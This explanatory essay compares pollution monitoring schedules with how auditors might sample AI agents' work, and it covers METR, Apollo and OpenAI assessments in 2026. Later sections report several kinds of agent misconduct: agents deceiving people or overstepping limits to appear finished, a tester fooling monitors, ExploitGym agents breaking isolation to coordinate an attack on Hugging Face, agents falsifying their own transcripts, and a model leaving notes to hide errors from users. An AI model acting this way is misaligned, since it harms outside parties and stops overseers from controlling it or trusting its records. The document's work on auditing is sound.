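*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021, *American Economic Review*) compared pollution on monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 sites that used the six-day calendar between 2001 and 2013. Most of these sites recorded nothing on five days out of six, so Zou used a NASA satellite that passes over at about 10:30 each morning and estimates the particles in the air from how much sunlight they block. Like flight recorders and electronic soap dispensers, the satellite keeps measuring when no auditor is present, though it can't show what factories do at night.

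Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, with a 95% interval of about 0.8% to 2.4%. The five unmonitored days did not differ significantly from one another, so pollution dipped on the monitored day and then returned to its usual level. Zou notes that the gap is about as large as the difference between weekdays and weekends.

He also looked for a gap where nobody had a reason to avoid monitoring. Sites with daily monitors showed no significant gap, but that estimate is imprecise enough that its 95% interval includes 1.6%. A better test uses 490 sites that stopped monitoring. The EPA's calendar continued after each site closed, so Zou could still compare scheduled days with other days in the same place. The gap was 2.1% while the sites operated, and it disappeared after they closed.

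The gap was much larger than the overall average, at more than 7%, when a county's average pollution for the previous month was above 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the annual limit at the time. Zou found no gap when pollution had been far below the limit.

A gap of 7% could change a county's legal status. Suppose the monitors record an average of 14.5 micrograms, and pollution is 7% higher on the other five days of each cycle. The true average is then 15.3, over the limit. This calculation assumes that ground-level pollution varies in proportion to the satellite's measure and that the gap lasts all year. But the gap was this large only after bad months, and the EPA averages three years of readings, so the effect on most counties would be smaller.

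### Who could respond to the calendar

When a monitoring site closed, pollution on the formerly monitored days rose by about 2.3% compared with similar sites that stayed open. Pollution on the other days barely changed. Zou infers that people had been cutting pollution on monitored days and not making up for it later. The evidence against postponement is fairly weak, however, because work moved from one day to five others would raise pollution on each by less than half a percent, which is hard to detect even in his data.

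Local governments may have contributed to the gap, because the EPA can require stricter rules for factories and withhold money for roads when a county breaks the limits. When local governments expect bad air, they issue public warnings and ask people to drive less and save energy. Zou found that they were about 10% more likely to begin a warning on a monitored day. The difference is only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings he studied, too few to explain a national gap, but it is the most direct evidence that officials took the monitoring schedule into account.

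The evidence about factories is less direct. Counties with many jobs in wood products were more likely to have large gaps. Wood plants ran at about 60% of capacity, so they could presumably do less on one day without losing much output. This would be costly for coal power plants, which often run around the clock. Zou has no records of individual plants slowing down on monitored days, and counties with many wood plants may differ from others in ways he didn't measure.

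An auditor of AI agents can ask how easily a company could interrupt its agent's work. A company whose agent answers customers day and night can't easily stop it for an audit, but managers of an agent that rewrites old code can leave the risky jobs until the next day.

Four years after Zou's article, the EPA Office of Inspector General (2025), the agency's internal watchdog, also concluded that predictable, intermittent monitoring had led to underreported pollution. By October 2025, EPA's *Sampling Schedule Calendar* page offered calendars only up to 2024. EPA referred readers to a regional office for later ones, without giving a reason on the page. Removing the calendar from the website may make it less convenient for a factory to plan around the dates, but local agencies still need the dates to run their monitors.

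More frequent monitoring seems to help. At sites that monitored every third day, the gap was 0.3% and not statistically significant. The EPA often uses that schedule in more polluted areas, where the incentive to avoid monitoring should be greater. Zou did find a significant response at the every-third-day sites far from any daily monitor. Federal rules, as reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, generally require manual monitors for fine particles to run at least every third day unless the EPA approves a reduced schedule.

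### A simulated audit in twelve rounds

The closest equivalent for AI audits is a simulation. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a company that reports one figure about its system in each of 12 rounds, numbered 0 to 11. Each round represents half a year, the interval at which very large online platforms must report under the European Union's Digital Services Act.

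The figure is a share between 0 and 1, and a higher share makes the company look better. It could be the share of an AI system's decisions that meet some standard. The true share starts at 0.5 in the main simulations and drifts slightly at random. In each round the company reports a share, p, and the number of cases, n, on which it is based. If the auditor examines that round, the auditor learns the true share and flags the report when:

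|reported − true| > ε + z√(p(1 − p)/n)

Here ε is any extra error the regulator tolerates, which Burnat and Davidson set to 0, and z is 1.96, the multiplier for a 95% margin of error. With a reported share of 0.5 and 1,000 cases, the auditor flags any difference above 0.031.

An honest company can exceed that threshold by chance, and more audits make this more likely. Burnat and Davidson simulated an honest company whose reports contained ordinary sampling error. Four regular audits flagged it at least once in 16.5% of simulations. Raising z to allow for the number of audits reduced this to 4.0%. But regular audits then took an average of 4.2 rounds, up from 2.7, to catch a company that calculates its figure in five defensible ways and reports the highest.

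The table shows how many rounds pass before five audit plans catch three simpler kinds of misconduct. Whenever the company misreports, it overstates its share by 0.05. Burnat and Davidson started the true share at 0.3 for the last column.

| Audit plan | Misreports in every round | Knows the dates and misreports only between them | Misreports in every round, using only 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
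| One audit, in round 5 | 5.0 | Never | Never |
| Regular audits, in rounds 2, 5, 8 and 11 | 2.0 | Never | Never |
| Four random rounds | 1.3 | Never | Never |
| Regular audits with a minimum of 500 cases | 2.0 | Never | 2.0 |
| Audits in rounds 4 and 8, then every round after a suspicious result | 4.0 | Never | Never |

The first column depends only on when the first audit happens, because an overstatement of 0.05 is above the threshold of 0.031 and the first audit always catches it. In a real audit, the company's figure would also contain sampling error, which would hide an overstatement of that size in about one audit in nine.

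Random audits look faster than regular ones here because the regular ones start in round 2. If the auditor picked one of the first three rounds at random and then audited every third round, the average wait would be 1.0 round. Four fully random dates have an expected wait of 1.6 rounds, and the table shows 1.3 because of chance variation in the 30 simulations. Random dates are useful mainly because the company can't predict them, but in this table it knows them in advance.

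Burnat and Davidson caution that their data are synthetic and that they chose the size of the misreport and the numbers of cases so that each kind of misconduct would have a chance to work. The model includes no profits or penalties, so it can't show whether a real company would find misreporting worthwhile, and it doesn't estimate how common misconduct is. Zou's study is better evidence that people respond to published dates, but the simulation helps an auditor see which plans would fail if someone did respond to them.

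### Keeping the dates private

A company that knows the dates can report honestly in every audited round and overstate its share in all the others. With four audits in 12 rounds, it misreports in eight and the auditor finds no misreporting. Publishing more audit dates would leave fewer rounds for misreporting, but the company could still misreport in any unaudited round without being caught.

Burnat and Davidson then kept the random dates private and tried two simple strategies, both of which failed in all 30 simulations. In one, the company misreported in every round, and the auditor caught it after 1.3 rounds on average. In the other, the company guessed four audit dates, reported honestly on those and misreported on the rest, and the auditor caught it after 2.1 rounds on average.

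Detection isn't quite certain even against the second strategy. There are 495 ways to choose four rounds from 12, so the company would guess all four dates correctly about once in 495 attempts.

A company that misreported less often would be harder to catch. Four audits on private dates would have a one in three chance of catching it if it misreported in only one round, and a 58% chance if it misreported in two. Burnat and Davidson did not test this strategy, which might appeal to a company that needed to hide only one bad half-year. Private dates would still have limited the company to one or two dishonest rounds, instead of the eight it could risk when it knew the dates.

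### When a window contains too little evidence

Even an auditor who examines every round can miss misconduct if the company controls how much evidence each round contains. At a reported share of 0.5, reducing the number of cases from 1,000 to 100 widens the tolerance from 0.031 to 0.098, so an overstatement of 0.05 looks like sampling error. In the simulation, the company makes this reduction whenever its results are bad, with a true share below 0.4.

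Burnat and Davidson's remedy is a minimum sample size. If the auditor flags any report based on fewer than 500 cases, the first regular audit catches the company. The minimum does not address misreporting between known audit dates, and it still allows some in audited rounds. At exactly 500 cases the tolerance is 0.044, so a company could overstate its share by 0.04 and pass, although 1,000 cases would expose it.

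A fixed minimum also flags honest companies with little to report. A small firm whose agent handles 300 cases in half a year can't supply 500. The auditor could combine several rounds before reaching a verdict. Four rounds of 100 cases each have a combined tolerance of about 0.049, just small enough to reveal a steady overstatement of 0.05 in the simulation. But with real sampling error, the combined test would detect it only about half the time.

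Air monitoring has its own minimum-evidence rule, which typically requires a monitor to deliver at least 75% of its scheduled samples each quarter. A monitor scheduled to run every day can therefore miss about 22 days. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) examines whether local agencies used this allowance to skip days when they expected bad air.

Mu and colleagues began with a monitor on the roof of a fire station in Jersey City. It normally recorded data on 88% of scheduled days, but this fell by 28 percentage points on days when the city had warned of pollution. It missed about eight days over the 21 warnings they studied, instead of the usual two or three. They then tested 1,359 monitors and found clusters with similar patterns in 14 metropolitan areas. They estimate that fine-particle pollution at the monitors with suspicious patterns was above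 15 micrograms per cubic meter on 23% of the missing days.

EPA officials suggested an innocent explanation, that local agencies might take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for a period of bad air. That is possible, and the statistics can't establish intent. But either way, the missing days would make the air look cleaner on average than it was.

The EPA needs 75% of the samples to confirm that a county complies with the limit for fine particles, but it can find a violation from as few as 11 days in a quarter. An auditor of AI agents could similarly require a minimum number of runs before accepting a clean result, but act on serious misconduct even if the window contains only one run. Missing data would need to have consequences, however. The EPA calls a county with too few samples "unclassifiable", but in practice treats it like one that complies.

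The EPA's Acid Rain Program, which covers power plant emissions, has a stricter rule. Zou told Resources, an environmental policy magazine, that if a plant misses too much data, the EPA fills the gap with the highest recent reading. The plant therefore gains nothing by switching off its monitor on a bad day, and very little data goes missing.

The same approach would show an AI auditor how much missing runs could matter. Suppose a window should contain 100 runs, but the company supplies records for 75, and the agent broke a rule in 2% of those. If it never broke the rule in the other 25, the true rate is 1.5%. If it broke the rule in all of them, the rate is 26.5%. An auditor who reported only the 2%, or who replaced the window with a fuller one, would be assuming that the records were missing by chance. But the company may have paused the agent or lost the logs when things went wrong.

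### More audits after a suspicious result

Burnat and Davidson's other remedy is escalation. The auditor plans audits in rounds 4 and 8 but, if either audit finds a difference above 0.04, examines every later round. American nuclear regulators similarly add inspections after a serious finding.

If a company misreports in every round, escalation starts later than the regular plan but covers more of the misconduct. The first audit comes after four rounds, two later than under the regular plan. The auditor then examines every round, so only four dishonest rounds go unaudited instead of eight. In the model, the company keeps misreporting after the auditor catches it. A real company might stop, and the later start would then matter more.

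Escalation fails when the company knows the starting dates. It reports honestly in rounds 4 and 8, the auditor sees nothing suspicious, and the extra audits never begin. The company can then misreport in ten rounds, two more than under the regular plan.

It also doesn't make up for too little evidence. When the company uses only 100 cases, the overstatement of 0.05 is large enough to trigger extra audits but too small to exceed the wider tolerance, so the auditor examines eight rounds and flags none. A minimum sample size would have solved the problem in the first audit. Combining the two remedies therefore makes sense, although Burnat and Davidson didn't test them together.

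The trigger should also depend on the sample size. If the true share is 0.5, an honest report based on 1,000 cases is off by more than 0.04 about 1% of the time. With 100 cases, this happens about 42% of the time, so a small honest company would often face extra audits by chance.

An auditor of an AI agent could escalate by reading the logs for the days around a suspicious window or by doubling the number of windows for the next month. The average for the whole audit period should exclude these extra windows, like any others chosen around events.

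### Publishing the rule without the dates

An auditor can publish its method for choosing windows without publishing the resulting dates. It might state that it will draw 12 one-hour windows at random each quarter, needs at least 50 runs in total to accept a clean result, and will add windows if more than a certain share of runs break a rule. A company that knows this can keep the right logs and object in advance to anything unfair.

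The company may also worry that the auditor will choose dates after hearing about a bad week. The auditor can draw the dates at the start and give the company a digital fingerprint of the list, so the company can confirm at the end that nobody changed it.

Some rules reveal audit dates indirectly. A company that knows there will be exactly four audits can tell after the fourth that the remaining rounds won't be audited, like the violator in Dresher's inspection game who has seen the inspector make the last visit. In Burnat and Davidson's 12 rounds, an average of 1.6 rounds remain after the last of four random audits. The auditor could instead audit each round with an independent probability of one in three. There would still be four audits on average, but the company could never be sure that they were over. The auditor's workload would vary, and in slightly under 1% of cases there would be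 no audits at all.

Publishing other details of the rule can also help a company evade it. If the company knows that a difference above 0.04 triggers extra audits, it can overstate its share by 0.035. An audit of 1,000 cases would flag that overstatement but wouldn't trigger extra audits. It would be better to set the trigger no higher than the threshold for a violation, or to add a few extra audits at random so that a company that stays below the trigger may still face them.

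Dates are harder to keep private when the audited party has to prepare for each one. Zou doubts that a random calendar would work well for air monitoring, because filters need fieldwork and laboratory time. If the EPA gave local agencies the dates at the start of the year, the agencies might pass them on to polluters. He favours more frequent or continuous monitoring instead. An auditor who visits an AI company in person has a similar problem, since someone has to arrange access and may tell the team that runs the agent. The auditor can avoid this problem by reading stored logs instead.

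## Outside assessments inside AI companies in 2026

Outside evaluators have usually tested AI models in the last days or weeks before a release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that the time companies allowed varied from less than a week to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive people, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more time, evaluators can design tests for a particular model, fix the ones that don't work and repeat the rest. But a longer evaluation takes more company staff time and can delay a release.

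In 2026, several AI companies let outside evaluators examine how they used AI internally, in some cases for months. These assessments are the closest thing yet to observation windows inside AI companies. But the evaluators relied heavily on tests, company data and interviews, so the length of an assessment is a poor guide to how much ordinary work they observed.

### METR's pilot at four companies

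METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, ran a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The window ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers "rogue deployments", in which a set of agents runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make it highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring.

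METR judged what the agents could have done, and did not express that judgement as a share of runs. The 29-day window determined which models and safeguards the judgement covered.

METR measured the agents' abilities directly. It used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), when progress was easy to check, agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did much worse when a task required stealth or strategic judgement.

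For other evidence, METR relied on what the companies told it. It expected monitoring to work partly because the most advanced models solved hard problems by reasoning in words, which a monitor can read. That would be less reassuring if a company had trained a model to make its reasoning look legible. The companies said they had not done so intentionally, a claim that an auditor who only watched the agents for a month could hardly have checked.

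METR also collected incidents of agents misbehaving. Some came from system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities and risks. Companies reported others privately, and METR added cases of agents cheating in its own tests. It found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the tasks or appear to have finished them. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

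Incidents can show that a behaviour occurs, but an auditor can't calculate how often it occurs without knowing how many runs had no incident. The number of incidents a company finds also depends on how hard it looks. If two companies' agents misbehave equally often, but one company reviews every run and the other reviews one in ten, the first will find about ten times as many incidents.

The most intensive work took place only at Anthropic, where a METR researcher spent weeks playing the part of a misbehaving model to test the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But if the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR therefore thinks that current models, whose reasoning the monitors can read, would find it very hard to do the same.

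METR chose to assess companies over a fixed period, and to repeat the assessment periodically, instead of assessing each model when it came out. It considers this much more promising for judging the risk that a company's own agents will act against the company's wishes. Companies can use a model internally for months before releasing it, and the risk also depends on how they monitor the model. A fixed period also prevents a company from putting off the assessment by delaying a launch.

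The disadvantage is that the window may close just before an important change. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. In July, four months after the window closed, OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's conclusion may have been right for March, but by July it no longer described what agents were doing.

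### Silent exits and missing details

Any company could leave METR's pilot without publicity before it approved the use of its confidential information. The four named companies are therefore the ones that stayed. If a company with embarrassing results had left, readers might never have known that it took part.

A larger assessment with the same rule could be seriously misleading. Suppose ten companies joined and four had a serious weakness. If two of those four left after seeing their results, the published report would cover eight companies, two of which had the weakness. The share with the weakness would appear to be 25% instead of 40%, even if every statement in the report were true.

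METR gave each participating company a private report, and the company decided which confidential details METR could publish. METR says the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR itself judged what was important, and it says companies removed some interesting supporting details without an explicit note. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.

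Redactions impair the assessor's own judgement less than a company's withdrawal does. METR had already seen the information companies redacted and could take it into account, but when a company withdraws, the assessment loses all of that company's evidence.

The companies had no right to approve the final public report, which METR describes as an improvement on some earlier agreements. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments. It acknowledges that its need for good working relationships influenced the terms, including the option for companies to withdraw without public disclosure. An auditor could instead publish the list of participants at the start and name any that withdraw, though some companies might then refuse to join.

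### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its second assessment, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers worked on the assessment.

In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that a survey of how staff used AI models provided little evidence about the overall risk. Its objections included the sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the survey. By October, in informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these estimates very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026). People had put little effort into their answers,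 and a company doesn't speed up by the same factor as an individual employee.

METR relied more on historical data. Anthropic combines benchmark scores into an index of its models' capabilities, and METR found that this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged more broadly that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

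The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 describes the statistical uncertainty in the growth of one index, while the wider range also reflects METR's doubts about whether that index is a good measure of progress. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent increase look larger. For example, a rise from 10 points a year to 19 would be a 1.9-fold increase, but if a more typical earlier rate was 13 points, the recent rate would be only about 1.5 times normal.

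Watching for longer would have done little to narrow the interval, because each new model adds only one point to the series. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, so another 11 weeks at the company might have added two or three more points. Access to those unreleased models did affect the result. The system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 had given an estimated acceleration of 1.7 times, and METR says its own figure was higher because it included newer internal models.

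The cause of the acceleration is less certain than its size. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not responsible. It attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. The estimate required judging what Anthropic's researchers would have achieved without AI, which nobody could observe. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and quotes METR's report at length, the evidence METR received included about 15 interviews and records of computing use, research efficiency, staff numbers and spending on AI agents.

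Anthropic still had considerable influence over what METR learned. METR worked most closely with two Anthropic staff members, who collected data, analysed it and commented on the work. They were probably the best people to explain the figures, but their assumptions could have affected several pieces of evidence at once. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics. Anthropic also refused a small number of METR's requests for data, which could have biased METR's conclusions.

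Anthropic also had the right to redact confidential information from the published report. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement much more than they should. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. If METR is right about the acceleration, the concern about speeding up other companies is serious, but outsiders can't judge whether it justified each redaction.

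METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration in the company's AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. An auditor with access only to the public version could not have discovered this.

Anthropic's figure may not apply to its competitors. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI, using a similar measure, found only a small increase in its own rate of progress. The two companies may really differ, or their benchmarks and historical periods may not be comparable. OpenAI released richer data than Anthropic allowed METR to publish, but it was assessing itself.

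### Six evaluators with employee access

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies bring in outside evaluators to work alongside their staff. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to do the same and give them "employee-like access". People now call such assessors embedded evaluators.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. McCandlish says the arrangement is separate from the 11-week assessment, which began earlier.

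The publication terms are also stronger. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings and can require only narrowly defined redactions. METR may question those redactions in public without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic is developing two lower tiers of access for other evaluators. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has the lowest tier of access. It is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

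UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to permanently placing government inspectors in large banks. Embedded evaluators, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants, can investigate something odd without arranging another visit. But unlike a bank, which can't choose its regulator, Anthropic chose METR and gives it access voluntarily.

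METR takes no payment for its assessments, though companies supply the access and computing credits it needs. During the 11-week assessment, one of the report's co-authors received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR has since changed its rules to require anyone in that position to withdraw from the work.

METR's six-person team can examine only a small part of a large AI company. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the team will spend most of its time just keeping up with internal documents. The team will have to choose what to examine, so it matters who decides and whether the choice includes any random samples.

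### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the company offered access to some of the resources its researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of a model saved during training. Each assessor gets the access its assessment needs.

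| Assessor | Subject | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |
| METR | Harmful or unintended behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | METR sets priorities within the agreed access; a second assessment, of monitoring, has only preliminary agreement |
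| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests after training are adequate | In 2027, it also plans to examine how the results affect release decisions |

The plans for 2027 come from Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The choice of observation window matters most for the claim about internal use. One confirmed attempt would disprove that claim, but finding none in one month would be only weak evidence about other months.

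UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, so four months of work inside OpenAI may produce evidence about a shorter period. Suppose Apollo could read the records from only four of sixteen weeks, and a model had attempted subversion in just one of the sixteen. If Apollo chose its four weeks at random, it would have a 25% chance of including that week. If OpenAI influenced the choice, nobody could calculate the chance without knowing how.

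Limits on interviews create a similar problem. Apollo can have substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI approves, although it can suggest others. If one in ten relevant employees knows about a problem, fifteen interviews with randomly chosen employees would have a 79% chance of including at least one who knows. The auditor couldn't rely on that figure if OpenAI chose the fifteen, because managers might avoid people likely to complain or, in good faith, choose the best-informed people.

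In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, criticised the restrictions, arguing that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Old messages would be especially useful to an auditor because employees wrote them before they knew an outsider might read them. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

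The terms give Apollo some protection. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. Apollo can therefore use an employee's tip to decide where to look, as nuclear inspectors do with workers' allegations.

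Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the programme does not meet Altman's promise. On the published terms, he is right that it falls short, because an employee who could speak only to approved colleagues and couldn't read Slack would not have ordinary access. But access to saved versions of a model and its training records is far more than outside evaluators usually received before a release, and it may be enough for some of the questions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also links the assessments to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with the US government.

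### What evaluators have proposed

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that more than 100 people signed in September, sets out five conditions. The signatories want evaluators to be independent, transparent about their work and protected from retaliation. They also want companies to use several evaluation organisations with different expertise and to give them access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees, including candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff. OpenAI does not fully meet the access condition because it restricts interviews.

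The letter sets no minimum length for an assessment, no interval between assessments and no method for choosing which days or records to examine. A company could meet all five conditions for one week and then not invite anyone back for two years. The letter's redaction rule also allows exceptions for intellectual property, security and public safety. Anthropic could argue that these exceptions cover much of what it removed from METR's report, so the rule alone might not have made the evidence public.

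Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model are not enough to detect scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers do not share. It wants outsiders to examine the last stages of training, including earlier versions of the model, the rewards it received and how the company responded to warning signs. OpenAI has reported that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors from users. An assessor who read the training records would have a better chance of finding such instructions than one who tested only the finished model.

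The natural unit for this kind of assessment is a training run, however many weeks it takes. An auditor could divide the run into stages and examine some records from each. But training records can't show how the finished agent behaves with real users and tools, so the auditor would still need observation windows during deployment.

METR has published its own proposal for assessing the risk that companies lose control of their AI. It covers internal incidents, whether agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is accelerating research. According to Reuters, METR wants companies to allow private interviews with staff, permit prompt publication, and disclose limits on access and any redactions. In its report on the pilot, METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, which would leave about eight or nine months between the two windows.

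*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit can justify. They range from an audit of limited duration to continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The highest level includes inspections at short notice, an important addition to embedded access because employees who see the same six evaluators every day know which conversations to avoid in front of them. As in nuclear safeguards, though, a surprise visit is useful only if the company can't hide or change the evidence before the inspectors reach it.

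### A year between audits

Some governments are beginning to require outside audits. The Illinois law SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. A yearly audit may work well for a company's written policies, staff training or system for reporting incidents, if these change slowly. It is much less suitable as the only check on models that a company replaces every few months.

If a company replaced its main internal model every two months, it would do so six times between annual audits. Six months after an audit, the auditor's verdict would apply to a model three generations old. Even if the company had kept the same safeguards, the auditor would not know whether they still worked against a more capable model.

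METR's estimate offers a rough way to adjust the time between audits. If Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before, they make as much progress in 6.3 months as they used to make in a year. The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 gives a range of about four to eight months. If yearly audits were just frequent enough at the old rate, they would be too infrequent now. But risk may grow faster or slower than benchmark scores, so this doesn't prove that Anthropic needs an audit every six months.

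An annual audit can cover the whole year if the auditor selects observation windows from every month's stored records. A December audit that examined only the models in use that month would miss a harmful act by a model the company had replaced in the spring. A law that requires an annual audit therefore needs to specify the period the audit must cover and the records the company must keep.

AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, recommends testing again after significant changes to a deployed system, such as adding web search or other new tools, or fine-tuning for a particular field. It also lists outside developments, such as a new method for getting around a model's safeguards. An auditor could open extra observation windows after events like these, between annual audits.

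Someone would still have to decide which changes were significant. Anthropic would probably not have called in an auditor for the small edit that told Claude Code to write less, so an auditor would also need some randomly timed windows to have a chance of catching the effects of such edits.

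## Sampling from logs, replaying past work and adding probes

An auditor can sample dates from stored logs after the work is done, when it is too late for the company or the agent to prepare. An AI agent works through text and software commands, so a log can hold almost everything it read, wrote and did, whereas an inspector at a nuclear plant can't go back and watch a past night shift.

Sampling from logs works only if the log is complete and unaltered, and the auditor has a legal right to read it and enough context to judge each action. The company also has to keep the log long enough. If it deletes logs after 30 days, an auditor who arrives at the end of a quarter can draw dates only from the last 30 days.

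### The records of the July incident

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how hard these conditions are to meet. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some found a way to message one another, usually after receiving a task that a mistake had made impossible. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files to the main message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July.

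Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records they read dated from 7 July or later. The window covered the attack well but not the history of the behaviour behind it, because agents had been using similar message boards in training since May. The agreed scope also excluded the period after 13 July, when agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems.

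On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning, and then about 200 more. It had found them by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the message board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the set held only about 30% of the relevant activity. It then searched a week of ExploitGym runs for the board's name and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set.

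Once the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, they sampled another 100 messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and identified the likely author of six more. METR concluded that it had a little over 90% of the activity on the board. The 95% interval for 93 out of 100 is about 86% to 97%.

Other auditors could copy this check, which resembles an accountant picking delivery notes at random and looking for the matching invoices. It can't reveal activity that is missing from both records, such as messages that agents exchanged elsewhere. It also over-represents agents that post often, because an agent with 500 messages is 500 times as likely to come up as an agent with one.

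The logs were not fully trustworthy either. The agents' recorded reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts, though OpenAI had not set one up. Many of them looked for ways to falsify the record, and over 7% of the transcripts contained false entries. All the false entries METR found were small, obvious experiments, and it found no agent that had managed to rewrite earlier parts of its transcript, but more skilful falsification would have been harder to detect.

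Even if an agent can't know which days an auditor will read, it may tamper with the whole log, so the auditor needs a record that the agent can't access.

The transcripts also showed only roughly when each run began and ended, not when each action took place. The investigators estimated the action times from moments when an agent had happened to see a clock. When they tested this method on about 139,000 known times, the typical error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours, which would put an action in the wrong observation window.

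### Why 700 agents are not 700 observations

Nearly three in five of the 1,200 agents on the message board joined the attack. That share would have a margin of error of less than 3 percentage points if the agents had acted independently. But about 95% of the participants were copies of one internal model, OpenAI had launched them in batches, and they read the same messages. One agent also assigned work to many others, and nine of 30 agents that METR chose at random had received assignments that traced back to it.

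Treating the agents on the board as one group is more accurate. Even with an intra-window correlation of 0.05, a single group of 1,200 would provide about as much information as 20 independent agents. The real correlation was probably much higher, but nobody can estimate it from one group. An auditor would have to compare many such groups to learn how often agents that can communicate end up attacking someone.

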